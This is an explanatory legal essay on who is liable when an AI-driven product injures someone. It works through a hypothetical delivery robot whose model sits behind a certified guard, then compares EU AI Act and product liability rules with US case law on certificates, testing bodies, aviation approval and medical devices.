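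Under the three rules in the list, the firm that first marketed the system stops being the regulated provider of that system. It must still give the new provider information, technical access and other help, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider could therefore avoid this duty by including such a restriction in its terms of use.

Article 25(4) also requires the regulated provider and the supplier of a model or other component to set out in a written agreement what information, capabilities and technical access the supplier will give. For the robot, a sensible agreement would cover the model's rate of unsafe turns, its test conditions and notice of any update. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose AI models have separately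 had to document them for firms that build on them.

In May 2026, Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The agreement also appears to leave AI in machinery such as delivery robots to the EU's machinery rules, to which the Commission would add AI requirements.

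A guard might also affect whether a system is high-risk. For AI inside a product, this depends partly on whether the AI is a "safety component". The Act's 2024 definition covers a component that performs a safety function, and also one whose failure endangers people. An integrator could argue that the fixed guard performs the safety function and the model only drives, but it would still have to show that the guard makes the model's failures harmless. An accident would be strong evidence that the guard does not.

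None of this decides who compensates the woman. A model provider that has passed on its regulatory role is still the maker of a component under article 8 of the directive. Article 10 connects the directive to the AI Act, because breaking a mandatory safety requirement can create a presumption of defect. The AI Act's postponed duties will not yet apply in the first months of the new liability law, so to use the presumption then, she will have to rely on a different safety requirement.

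### The missing rule about sharp turns

Suppose a German court hears the case over the woman's accident in 2029, and article 25, or a copy of it in the machinery rules, covers the robot. The guard worked as written but had no rule about sharp turns.

The integrator is very probably liable. People on a pavement are entitled to expect that a delivery robot will not turn into them, and the integrator chose the guard's rules. As the regulated provider, it also had to identify foreseeable risks. If its analysis never considered turning, it would have breached that duty, and the injured pedestrian could use the breach to have the court presume a defect.

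If the model matched an accurate data sheet and was suitable for use with an adequate guard, it may not be defective, and the provider would not need a defence. If the model swerved more often than the provider had disclosed, the claimant has a good case against the provider. The provider would then need the defence in article 11(1)(f) and would point to the missing rule. The integrator would produce its written agreement with the provider and ask why the provider had not disclosed how often the model swerved. This dispute could decide the recourse claim even if it did not affect the claimant's compensation.

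### The guard that somebody switched off

Now suppose the guard did have the rule, but it kept stopping the robot in crowds, and the delivery company's technician switched it off.

The delivery company may be liable in negligence, which the directive leaves to national law. It might also count as a manufacturer under Article 8(2), which covers a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service or supplies it to others. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger.

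The integrator faces questions whether or not its risk assessment foresaw that operators would switch the guard off. If it did, the change may not be substantial, in which case the delivery company is not a manufacturer, and the woman will ask why the integrator sold a robot with a switch it expected people to misuse. If it did not, the delivery company may count as a manufacturer, but the integrator has to explain how it overlooked something so ordinary.

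The integrator's best argument is that the robot was safe when it left the factory. This works if the technician had to bypass a lock to turn off the guard. The argument is weaker if the switch was in a settings menu, because courts consider foreseeable use when deciding whether a product is defective. If the robot was defective, the technician's act does not reduce the integrator's liability. If the integrator could send updates and could see from its servers that the guard was off, the claimant could also argue that the robot lacked a safety update.

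The design defence is weaker for the provider here than in the case of the missing rule, because the robot's design included a suitable guard and article 11(1)(f) does not mention what an operator does afterwards. The provider would have to argue either that its model was not defective, since it could expect customers to use the model with a guard, or that the robot became defective only after the sale.

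The regulations require an operator to follow the instructions for use, and the technician probably did not. If switching off the guard was a substantial modification, article 25 makes the delivery company the regulated provider of that robot instead of the integrator. The woman could still sue the integrator over the switch.

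## Is a certificate a defence, and can the certifier be sued?

If the woman with the broken hip sues in the United States, the integrator will want the jury to see its certificate. The judge will probably allow that, but the certificate is unlikely to end the case.

Under section 4 of the 1998 Restatement, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the rule aims to reduce. A product that complies can still be defective, because courts treat compliance only as evidence, and it rarely wins the case for the manufacturer. Federal approval of aircraft and some medical devices, however, may displace state-law claims altogether.

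The rule on compliance comes from cases about accidents at railway crossings. In *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a railway could be negligent even if it had taken every precaution the statute required. The Court reasoned that no legislature could decide in advance what care each crossing would need.

### Why compliance is usually only a minimum

Critics say that this treatment shows too little respect for expert regulators. The law professor Geistfeld (2014) disagrees, because a court can accept everything a regulator decided and still find a defect. Suppose a regulator considers whether delivery robots need a side sensor, which would cost $400 per robot each year. It looks only at people standing ahead of the robot, and finds that the sensor would prevent $250 of injuries to them. It leaves the sensor out of its rules. But the sensor would also prevent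 $300 of injuries to people beside the robot, which the regulator never considered. If *B* is the cost of the precaution, and *PL*₁ and *PL*₂ are the expected losses it would prevent in the two groups, then:

*PL*₁ < *B* < *PL*₁ + *PL*₂

250 < 400 < 550

The regulator correctly answered the question it considered, but a jury has to consider everyone the robot foreseeably endangers, so the jury could still find that the robot needed the sensor.

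In Geistfeld's view, compliance should be a complete defence only if the regulator considered every risk the injury claim covers, and the technology, the costs and the known dangers have not changed since its decision. If the sensor's price fell to $200, it would be worth fitting just to protect the people ahead, and the regulator's old decision would carry little weight.

The Restatement's official comment is similar but more cautious. A court *may* treat compliance as decisive if the standard is recent, addresses the issue in dispute, and came from a full, fair and expert process. Compliance deserves little or no weight if somebody gave false information to the agency that set the standard or certified the product, or withheld information it needed. On that wording, an integrator that hid nothing could still lose the benefit of an agency's certificate because its model provider had hidden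 the swerving.

Montana law is less favourable to manufacturers. Geistfeld reports that the state's supreme court rejected the Restatement's compliance rule in 2009, in a case against the child-seat maker Evenflo, because the rule conflicted with Montana's strict product liability law. No other state high court had rejected the rule when he wrote.

European law has a complete but narrow defence. Under article 11(1)(d) of the European Union's directive, a firm is not liable if it proves that the defect is "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". If a law forced every delivery robot to brake at full strength whenever someone came within two metres, and the braking threw a heavy parcel onto a child, the integrator could say that it had no lawful way to build a gentler robot. It could not say this about a law that capped the robot's speed at 6 km/h, since it was free to choose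 a lower speed. A certificate that the integrator obtained voluntarily does not provide this defence, because it is not a legal requirement.

Compliance can still help in Europe when the court decides whether there was a defect, because article 7(2)(f) requires the court to consider safety requirements, among other circumstances. The integrator could argue that people on a pavement were not entitled to expect more safety than the law required. The woman could answer that the law did not cover sharp turns.

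### Private standards as shields and swords

The robot's certificate came from a testing body, and its specification may follow a private standard such as ASTM's. Section 4 of the Restatement covers only statutes and regulations, so breaking a private standard does not automatically make a product defective. *Swords and Shields* (Marchant, 2025) reviews how American courts treat such standards and applies the findings to automated vehicles, for which federal regulators had not adopted special safety standards.

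He found that nearly all states let both sides use private standards as evidence. Conformity can help the defendant and non-conformity can help the claimant, but neither is conclusive. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), for example, the California Supreme Court allowed evidence of industry custom to show that a manufacturer had acted reasonably. In a 2011 New Jersey case, a federal court held that a staircase's failure to meet an ASTM standard was enough for a jury to find the stairs unsafe, although the standard was not binding and the jury could find it unpersuasive.

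Courts give more weight to standards from established bodies such as ASTM, and to those that a whole industry has accepted. The opposing party can argue that a standard is outdated or too favourable to industry. A Wisconsin court once upheld the exclusion of a ladder standard, reasoning that it was not evidence of industry custom because the committee included people from outside the industry. Marchant calls this wrong-headed, and a broader committee does not seem to make a safety standard less useful.

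Pennsylvania is the exception. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), its supreme court barred manufacturers from using industry standards as a defence to strict liability, because strict liability depends on whether the product was safe, not on whether its maker behaved reasonably. An integrator sued there could use its certificate as evidence against a negligence claim, but might not be able to use it against a strict liability claim in the same trial.

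By mid-2025, no maker of automated vehicles had publicly committed to any of the five main safety standards that Marchant describes, and nobody offered independent certification of compliance with them. Without certification, a jury has to work out for itself whether a complicated machine meets a complicated standard. An integrator with a certified guard has an advantage because an outside body has already checked the guard against a standard.

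How much the certificate helps depends on who wrote the specification. If the testing body checked the guard against a published standard, the integrator can argue that the guard met requirements many experts had considered. If it checked only that the guard enforced the integrator's own two rules, it never judged whether those rules were good. The woman's lawyer might then produce a standard that the guard does not meet. IEEE 2846, for instance, lists the foreseeable behaviour of other road users that designers of automated vehicles should assume. It was not written for pavement robots, but it would be awkward for an integrator whose stopping rule assumes that pedestrians stand still.

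The certificate may matter most for punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish reckless or malicious conduct. Marchant reports that most states treat conformity with standards as a presumptive defence against punitive damages. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit reasoned in 1993 that conformity helps show a manufacturer did not consciously disregard a danger. This defence could save an integrator a great deal of money without reducing the woman's compensation for her injury.

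The protection is incomplete, because courts have allowed punitive damages against manufacturers that met the standard but resisted a safer design to save money, or knew of a remaining danger and did not warn about it. An integrator with twenty reports of robots swerving into people would be in that position, whatever its certificate covered. Marchant also notes that jurors can be especially harsh when a product sold as a safety improvement hurts someone, which is a particular risk for a firm that advertises its guard.

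### Harm outside the specification

A certificate helps least when the accident involved a danger the specification did not address. Marchant cites *Lutz v. National Crane* (1994), in which the Montana Supreme Court held that a judge may keep a standard from the jury if it does not address the risk the alleged defect created. Section 4 has a similar limit, because compliance counts only for the risks the rule aims to reduce.

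The guard's certificate covers only speed and stopping distance, and assumes a dry pavement. Its value to the integrator changes with the woman's complaint:

| Her complaint | Likely value of the certificate to the integrator |
|---|---|
| 6 km/h is too fast for a crowded pavement | Substantial if the certifier judged the limit itself, small if it only checked that the guard enforced it |
| The guard had no rule about sharp turns | Little or none, and a judge may exclude it |
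| The robot could not stop on a wet pavement | Little, and it proves that the integrator knew dry ground mattered |
| A programmer left out the braking delay | None, because the guard did not meet the specification |

The certificate can help the claimant in the wet pavement case. Without its list of assumptions, she might have to prove that the integrator should have thought about rain. The list shows that the integrator knew its guard needed dry ground, so she can ask why it sold the robot in a rainy city. The integrator's best answer would be that it gave the delivery company the same list in the manual.

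### Does the integrator's certificate protect the model provider?

The certificate gives the model's provider very little protection, because the certifier examined only the guard. Nobody applied the specification to the model, so the provider cannot claim that the model complied with it.

The certificate can still support the provider's argument that it sold the model for use behind a guard, since an outside body had tested this customer's guard. A provider that asked for the certificate before delivering the model acted with some care, while one that learned of it during the lawsuit cannot cite it as evidence of care. Neither provider can use it to answer a complaint about hidden error rates. The certificate also has no bearing on whether the provider acted recklessly, so it offers no real protection from punitive damages.

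The separation also benefits the provider. If the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule, the breach counts against the robot, and the woman would still have to show what was wrong with the model.

### TÜV Rheinland and the breast implants

A certifier does not make or sell the robot, and the EU directive does not list certifiers among the liable firms. A testing body also does not present itself as the manufacturer by putting its test mark on a robot. A person who sues a certifier generally has to show that it owed them a duty to be careful and that it was careless.

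The largest dispute of this kind concerned silicone breast implants made by the French firm Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Before PIP could sell the implants, EU law required an approved private body, called a notified body, to check its quality system and design documents. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do this. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP was filling implants with industrial silicone, and PIP soon became insolvent. The reinsurer Gen Re counted more than 400,000 potential claimants worldwide, and thought that many sued the notified body because PIP did not have enough liability insurance. PIP's policy also covered only harm in French territory. According to Neumann's *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*, the EU's Court of Justice did not treat this limit as unlawful discrimination.

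Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV. TÜV had visited PIP eight times in ten years, always by appointment, and had never inspected PIP's business records or ordered a test of an implant. Schmitt argued that checking the invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud.

The German courts asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of TÜV. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or read business records. But it had to stay alert, and if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps needed to find out whether the certificate should stand. The court also held that notified bodies do this work to protect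 patients, but that this did not give patients a right to compensation under EU law, even though the rules required notified bodies to carry liability insurance. National law would decide whether patients could claim compensation.

Schmitt then lost in Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof. The court held in *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017) that TÜV had breached no duty, because it had no reason for suspicion before December 2008. PIP had switched to the approved silicone before each visit and shown the inspectors matching paperwork. Schmitt pointed to an American warning from 2001, but it concerned implants filled with salt water, and TÜV had learned of it only in 2011. She had also filed a French regulator's report that might have helped her, but had not explained its contents to the lower courts in time. The judges did not accept that the product's high risk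 was itself a warning sign.

A health insurer did better three years later. It sought about €50,000 for operations on 26 women, and the lower courts had ruled that TÜV could not be liable to patients at all. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) overturned that. Patients could not rely on TÜV's contract with PIP, because PIP had made it to get its product onto the market. But the statutory rules on notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, so a body that carelessly breaches them can be liable. The court sent the case back to the appeal court in Nuremberg, which had not examined whether TÜV was careless.

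The French courts eventually reached a different result. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the ruling in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that reversal in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV had been negligent. The same eight appointments could therefore satisfy a German court but not a French one. EU rules for medical devices now require notified bodies to make a surprise visit at least once every five years.

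In the robot case, much would depend on whether the law required the certificate. If it did, a German court might find that the certification rules protect pedestrians, as one has for patients. If the integrator sought the certificate only to impress customers, the woman would have no such rules to rely on, and the contract between the integrator and the testing body would probably not help her either.

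### Testing laboratories, regulators and ship surveyors

American courts have sometimes let injured people sue testing laboratories. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a fire extinguisher exploded and injured the plaintiff. Underwriters' Laboratories had tested and approved the design. A federal court in Delaware refused to dismiss the negligence claim against the laboratory before trial, although it did not find the laboratory liable.

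Such claims usually rest on a rule in the American Law Institute's 1965 summary. A firm that undertakes a service for a customer, and should recognise that the service protects third parties, must perform it with reasonable care. It is liable to a third party if its carelessness increased the danger, if it took over a duty its customer owed to that person, or if somebody's reliance on its work led to the injury. The woman never saw the certificate, but she could argue that the delivery company relied on it when it bought the robots.

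The organisation that writes a standard is harder to sue than the laboratory that tests a product against it. *Good governance of private standardization and the role of tort law* (Verbruggen, 2019) found that American courts have mostly held that standards bodies owe no duty to people injured by a bad standard, because a standard hurts nobody until another firm uses it and because judges worry about the cost of liability and the number of lawsuits. One exception came in 1996, when the New Jersey Supreme Court held that an association of blood banks owed a duty to a patient who had caught HIV from a transfusion. Still, the woman would have a better chance against the testing body that examined this guard than against ASTM.

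If the certifier is a federal agency, an injured person who sues it will usually lose. *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) arose from a fire in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 near Paris, which killed most of the people on board. The airline and the victims' families said that federal regulators had been negligent in certifying an aircraft whose waste bins did not meet the fire rules. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The federal government accepts liability for some negligence by its employees, but not for their discretionary decisions. The aviation agency had decided to make the manufacturer responsible for compliance and to check only some of its work. That was a policy choice about how to use limited resources, and courts could not second-guess it in a damages suit.

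The immunity has limits. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed that officials had licensed a polio vaccine without first receiving test data that the law required. Officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory step. An agency would probably keep its immunity if it chose to test only one guard in ten, but it might lose it by skipping a compulsory test.

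In Britain, the House of Lords protected a private certifier from liability in *The Nicholas H* (1995). The hull of a ship carrying metal cracked during a voyage. A surveyor from a classification society, which inspects ships and certifies their condition, first called for permanent repairs but then let the ship continue with temporary ones. The ship sank within days. Because the law capped the shipowner's liability, the cargo owners recovered only part of their loss from the shipowner and sued the society for the rest.

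By four votes to one, the judges held that the society owed the cargo owners no duty. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, both of whom could insure. A duty would add another layer of insurance and might make societies reluctant to survey the ships that most needed surveying. The judges also gave weight to the society's non-profit work for safety at sea.

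These reasons apply less well to a pedestrian with a broken hip. She never negotiated over the risk, and the testing body may be an ordinary business. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to an injured passenger. The pedestrian's claim looks closer to the passenger's than to the cargo owners'.

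Even where the certifier owes a duty, the duty probably covers only what the specification covers. A testing body that agreed to check speed and stopping distance can say that nobody asked it to check sharp turns. If the missing rule caused the harm, the certificate would then be nearly useless to the integrator, and the woman would have a weak claim against the certifier. If the coding error caused it, the integrator would have no defence, but the certifier may have been careless to miss the error, so the woman could sue the certifier as well. That would matter most if the integrator, like PIP, had run out of money.

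The law professor Ronen Avraham has proposed a more deliberate exchange, which he describes in a review of Marchant's article for the online journal Jotwell. Doctors who followed approved guidelines would be completely immune from malpractice claims, but the private bodies that wrote the guidelines would be liable if the guidelines were inefficiently dangerous. He thinks full immunity would be riskier to grant to makers of automated vehicles, because they are large firms that influence their own standards. The same objection applies to an integrator that writes its own specification. Some recent bills would give certified AI systems a legal presumption in their favour, and anyone judging those bills should ask whether the certifier takes on any liability in return.

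## Does aviation approval protect the manufacturer or its suppliers?

In the United States, crash victims and their families sue aircraft manufacturers even though the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before it may fly. In one long case, a federal appeals court twice refused to treat the FAA's approval as a bar to suing, though an aircraft approval is probably more likely than any other certificate to be one.

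### Who answers to the FAA for a bought-in part

That court's second opinion, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive Corporation* (2018), describes four kinds of approval:

| Approval | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design of an aircraft or part works properly and meets the safety rules |
| Production certificate | The copies a manufacturer makes will match the approved design |
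| Airworthiness certificate | One particular aircraft matches the approved design and is fit to fly |
| Parts manufacturer approval | A firm may make replacement parts for an approved product |

A manufacturer must generally build to the design in its type certificate. It can make a minor change, meaning one with no appreciable effect on strength, reliability or anything else that matters for airworthiness, by any method the FAA accepts. The FAA must approve any other change in advance. The engineer who signs for the FAA may be one of the manufacturer's own employees, because the agency delegates much of this work.

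The type-certificate holder is also responsible for parts it buys. In 1966 the FAA gave the engine maker Lycoming a type certificate for an engine whose carburetor came from another firm, Marvel-Schebler. When users reported that the carburetor's screws were coming loose, the FAA wrote in a 1972 memo that these carburetors were part of the engine's design and were "not approved separately". Lycoming, as the certificate holder, had to correct any problems that arose in service.

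A firm that makes replacement parts needs its own approval. It must show that its part is identical to the approved one, or use tests and calculations to prove that it meets the airworthiness rules. A provider that sold a learned model to an aircraft manufacturer would probably be in Marvel-Schebler's position. The manufacturer would have to satisfy the FAA about the model, even if only the provider knew how it was trained.

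### The loose screws

In July 2005, David Sikkelee rented a Cessna and crashed just after taking off from an airport in North Carolina. He was killed and his brother was severely injured. David's widow, Jill, sued Lycoming and several other firms. She argued that vibration had loosened the screws holding the two halves of the carburetor together, so fuel leaked and the engine lost power.

The FAA originally required a safety wire to keep the screws in place. Lycoming asked to use lock tabs instead, and the FAA agreed. By 1972 the agency had sent Lycoming 45 reports of malfunctions or defects and asked what it proposed to do. Lycoming responded with a bulletin telling mechanics to check the screws and retighten them. In 2004 the firm that had taken over the carburetor business wrote to Lycoming about a pattern of loose screws, particularly on this type of Cessna, and suggested considering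 a different way of attaching the parts.

Lycoming built the engine in 1969, but it stayed in storage until 1998. After lightning struck the aircraft in 2004, a firm called Kelly rebuilt the carburetor from old halves and its own replacement parts, following Lycoming's design and instructions. Kelly had FAA approval to make such parts.

A trial judge ruled in 2014 that the type certificate showed Lycoming had met the federal standard of care. The Third Circuit reversed that ruling in 2016. It held that Congress had not removed aircraft product liability as a whole from state law and had not created a federal standard of care for people injured by defective aircraft. The FAA's rules are minimum standards, so a type certificate could not replace state law in every case.

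Lycoming then argued more narrowly that even if state law could apply in general, the company could not have obeyed it here without changing the design, which required the FAA's approval. The trial judge agreed, but in 2018 the Third Circuit reversed again, with one judge dissenting.

The two sides disagreed about which drug cases to follow. The U.S. Supreme Court had protected makers of generic drugs from some state claims because federal law requires them to copy the brand-name drug's formula and label. It had refused to protect a brand-name maker that was free to strengthen its own warning. The Third Circuit thought Lycoming was more like the brand-name maker because it could ask the FAA to approve a different design, and had done so many times. To escape the claim, Lycoming needed clear evidence that the FAA would have rejected the change.

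The dissenting judge had a fair point, because the brand-name drug maker could change its label before hearing from the regulator, while the aviation rules give manufacturers no such express right. The majority answered that this reasoning would make a manufacturer immune even if it knew about a danger and never asked to change its design. The choice was easier because the FAA had been pressing Lycoming to act and had once required the safety wire that Jill Sikkelee wanted. A manufacturer that had proposed a safer design and been refused would have a much stronger defence.

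The FAA took a position between the two. In a letter to the court during the 2016 appeal, it argued that its express approval of a design feature should block claims that the feature ought to have been designed differently, but that claims could go ahead over features it had left to the manufacturer. The Third Circuit considered its decision consistent with this position because the FAA also accepted claims over how a manufacturer dealt with problems that emerged after approval.

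The ruling let a jury decide whether the design was defective and had caused the crash, but did not itself make Lycoming liable. Lycoming also argued that it had no part in selling the rebuilt carburetor, and the court left the disputed state-law claims to the jury as well. Kelly had already settled. So the FAA placed responsibility for the part mainly on Lycoming, but the widow had been able to sue firms all along the supply chain.

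For a guarded model, the manufacturer's protection would depend partly on what the FAA had considered. Suppose the FAA approved an automatic landing system whose guard had no limit on sharp turns. If the agency had studied such a limit and rejected it as dangerous, the manufacturer could argue that state law required a design it was not allowed to build. *Sikkelee* suggests that a state-law claim could proceed if nobody had raised the question, or if reports of swerving had arrived after approval and the manufacturer had not asked to change the guard.

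### Eighteen years

Congress has given manufacturers of small aircraft one real protection, which depends on the aircraft's age. The *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* bars suits against the manufacturer over accidents that happen more than 18 years after the aircraft was first delivered. It covers FAA-certified aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that were not flying a scheduled passenger service, and it overrides any state law that would allow a later suit.

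Suppliers get the same protection as the aircraft's manufacturer. If a claimant alleges that a new part caused the accident, a separate 18-year period for that part starts when it is installed. The engine in the Sikkelee crash was 36 years old, but Kelly had rebuilt the carburetor the year before the crash. A claimant with an old aircraft therefore has good reason to look for a recently replaced part.

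Under this rule, if a retrained model counts as a new part, a provider that updates it every month would start a new 18-year period every month, at least for accidents that the update caused. The rule would then protect a guard left unchanged for 18 years but not the model behind it.

Two of the Act's four exceptions matter here. The Act does not protect a manufacturer that knowingly misled the FAA, or withheld required information, about something that contributed to the accident. It also does not block claims for victims who were not aboard. If a small delivery aircraft had hit the woman with the broken hip, she could sue regardless of the aircraft's age.

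The Third Circuit relied partly on this Act when it held that federal law had not displaced product liability claims in general. The Act's 18-year cut-off would have had little purpose if the type certificate had barred those claims from the start.

### An error in the government's data

An integrator usually relies on the provider's information about a model and may be unable to find every error. *Brocklesby v. United States*, a 1985 decision by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, shows that this may do little to protect the integrator from liability, even when the information comes from the government.

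On 8 September 1973 a World Airways cargo plane was descending through cloud towards Cold Bay, Alaska. The crew was using a chart that the publisher Jeppesen had drawn from the FAA's instructions for approaching the airport. The plane levelled off at 3,500 feet and flew into a mountain almost 5,000 feet high, killing all six people aboard. The airline and the families sued Jeppesen and the government.

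They argued that the approach should have included a curved route with a minimum altitude of 8,000 feet. Futey wrote in *Jeppesen Sanderson, Inc. v. United States*, a later ruling on who should bear the loss, that the FAA employee who designed the approach had included such a route, but a superior deleted it. After a 49-day trial, the jury awarded $11.63 million against Jeppesen.

Jeppesen argued on appeal that it was unfair to hold it strictly liable for accurately republishing a government procedure. According to the blog post *Spatial Products* (2008), the Ninth Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that Jeppesen had turned a text into a picture, mass-produced it and presented it as complete, so the chart was a product and Jeppesen was its manufacturer. Strict liability applied even if every defect in the chart came from the government. The court also noted that Jeppesen instructed employees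 in its manual to check procedures thoroughly, so the company could have found the error and asked for a correction.

The case helps plaintiffs who sue an integrator. An integrator that builds its guard around the provider's stated error rate uses someone else's information in its own product, and it can at least test the model before selling it. The case may also help against the provider, since a navigation model sold unchanged to many customers is more like a mass-produced chart than a plan drawn for one client. But the decision concerned charts, and courts have not agreed to treat software the same way.

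Before the trial, Jeppesen had given up its other rights to recover from the government in return for a promise to cover whatever share of a judgment resulted from the FAA's design of the approach. The two parties planned to ask the jury which cause it had found, but the judge refused to put those questions, and the jury returned a single verdict with no explanation. The government then told Jeppesen that it considered the agreement unenforceable, and settled with the victims for $5 million. Jeppesen paid the final judgment of about $12.8 million, plus further interest, in 1985.

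The two were still arguing in September 1990, 17 years after the crash. Judge Futey concluded that the jury had found two causes, the missing route and Jeppesen's failure to print a warning that the airport's radio signal was unreliable at low altitude. The government had published that warning in a separate booklet. Correcting either problem would have prevented the crash, so Futey told the parties to work out their shares of the fault.

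The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 44721* now requires the government to agree to indemnify a publisher for claims over a defective FAA procedure if the publisher depicted the procedure accurately and the defect was not obvious. The indemnity also covers data displayed in the cockpit, according to the eCFR's *§ 15.101 Applicability*. It came too late for Jeppesen, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 C.F.R. § 15.103 Exclusions* excludes claims first made before 19 December 1985.

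Victims can still sue the publisher, but the government ends up paying. No comparable rule makes a model provider pay for errors in its data sheet, so an integrator would have to negotiate a promise of payment from the provider. The integrator should also decide in advance who will determine the cause if a jury does not.

### Boeing and its suppliers

In the 737 MAX cases, the manufacturer, Boeing, accepted responsibility for parts supplied by other companies. The FAA had approved the aircraft with MCAS, the system that forced the nose down in response to false sensor readings. Rosemount Aerospace made the sensor, and its parent company, Rockwell Collins, supplied the MCAS software, according to AviationPros' *Boeing accepts sole responsibility for 737 MAX crashes*. Families of people killed in the March 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX sued all three companies.

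In November 2021 Boeing accepted sole liability for compensating the families, in an agreement that all but two of them signed. Aviation Week's *Boeing accepts sole liability for fatal 737 Max crash in Ethiopia* reported that Boeing admitted it had produced an airplane with an "unsafe condition" that helped cause the losses. Boeing also said it blamed nobody else, and the court permanently dismissed those families' claims against both suppliers. In exchange, Boeing avoided punitive damages and having to provide any more evidence about its liability.

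The suppliers may well have had good defences. The flight data suggested that something, possibly a bird, had disabled the sensor just as the plane took off, which would not make the sensor defective. The software followed Boeing's specification, according to aviation.travel's *Boeing 737 MAX settlement*, so its supplier probably did not substantially participate in the design. But no court ruled on either point. The suppliers left the case because of Boeing's agreement, and another manufacturer could blame its suppliers instead.

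The approval could hardly have helped Boeing, because the company had misled its regulators. In a January 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted conspiring to defraud the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company*.

Most of the families settled. In 2026 two Chicago juries awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo and $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan, an engineer with the UN World Food Programme, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026). Boeing had already accepted responsibility, so the juries were deciding how much it should pay, and their verdicts did not reject the FAA's approval.

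### What an applicant must show for a learned model

Aviation authorities are still working out how to approve machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has published early guidance in a concept paper. The agency expects applicants to analyse the system's safety and security, manage the risks of people working with it, and provide "learning assurance", which is evidence about how the model was developed. That includes showing that the training data are correct and representative and that the model is robust and free of unintended behaviour.

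The guidance covers systems that assist a human or work with one. It leaves more advanced automation, such as a plane that lands itself without a pilot, to later versions. EASA accepts no liability for the guidance, and following it does not guarantee approval. In November 2025 the agency moved towards formal rules with a proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07.

The industry standard is unfinished too. Europe's EUROCAE and the American body SAE are writing it together, as ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed it as a draft ahead of a meeting on 7 December 2026, with publication due by 31 December. Supporting documents, including worked examples, are due in June 2027.

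Until then, a manufacturer cannot show a jury that its learned system met the finished standard. But it may have better evidence, because EASA can apply its guidance through a document written for a single certification project. If that document discusses the exact behaviour that later caused an accident, it should carry more weight than a general standard that never mentions it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a study of a machine-learning system that keeps a plane on the runway's centre line after touchdown. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) treats the system as a hypothetical product and assigns it the strictest assurance level, because a steering error then could be catastrophic. The report is not FAA policy.

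Three cameras each feed a separate neural network, which estimates how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A filter in front of each network removes abnormal images. A conventional flight computer compares the three estimates and sends steering instructions to the autopilot. A human can override the autopilot in only one of the system's two versions.

The guard on the delivery robot checks what comes out of the model, but this filter checks what goes in, and the flight computer depends on the networks' answers to know where the plane is. Three networks help only if they fail at different times. Suppose each is wrong once in 1,000 landings and the computer follows the majority. If the errors are independent, at least two networks will be wrong together about three times in a million landings. If the networks are copies with the same weakness, all three will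 be wrong together once in 1,000 landings, so the extra cameras will not reduce the error rate.

The model in the study had a weakness of this kind. Its developers trained it on about 179,000 simulated images from morning, afternoon, night and overcast conditions, but its average squared error on test images was four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions. Using three cameras might not solve that, because all three would capture the same dark runway.

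Paul and colleagues therefore supplement the architecture with a written argument that the system has three "overarching properties". The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as another route to approval for software that existing standards cannot handle. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what is needed, correctness means that the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions, and innocuity means that anything in the system beyond what that behaviour requires does no unacceptable harm. The argument has to connect possible accidents to details such as the model's accuracy, robustness, and training and test data.

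An aircraft manufacturer that bought its model would need the provider's help to make that argument. ASTM's approach lets an integrator buy a model without its engineering records, but here those records are part of the case for approval. The manufacturer would still answer to the regulator, but the provider might have to hand over its night-time test results, explain its training data and help adapt the model to the aircraft. If a plane later ran off a runway at night, the approval file would show what the provider knew about its model's performance at night and how much its engineers had helped design the system around it.

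## Does medical-device approval protect the manufacturer or its suppliers?

Unlike aircraft approval, which leaves most injury claims open, medical-device approval can bar them, depending on how the device was reviewed by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates medical devices. Congress has also protected suppliers of parts for medical implants, in what is probably the clearest American example of a law that moves liability from a supplier to an integrator.

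### A burst catheter and a failed pacemaker

In 1996 a doctor was widening Charles Riegel's blocked coronary artery when the balloon catheter burst. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery, and he and his wife sued the catheter's maker, Medtronic. The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) ruled 8–1 for Medtronic in *Riegel v. Medtronic*.

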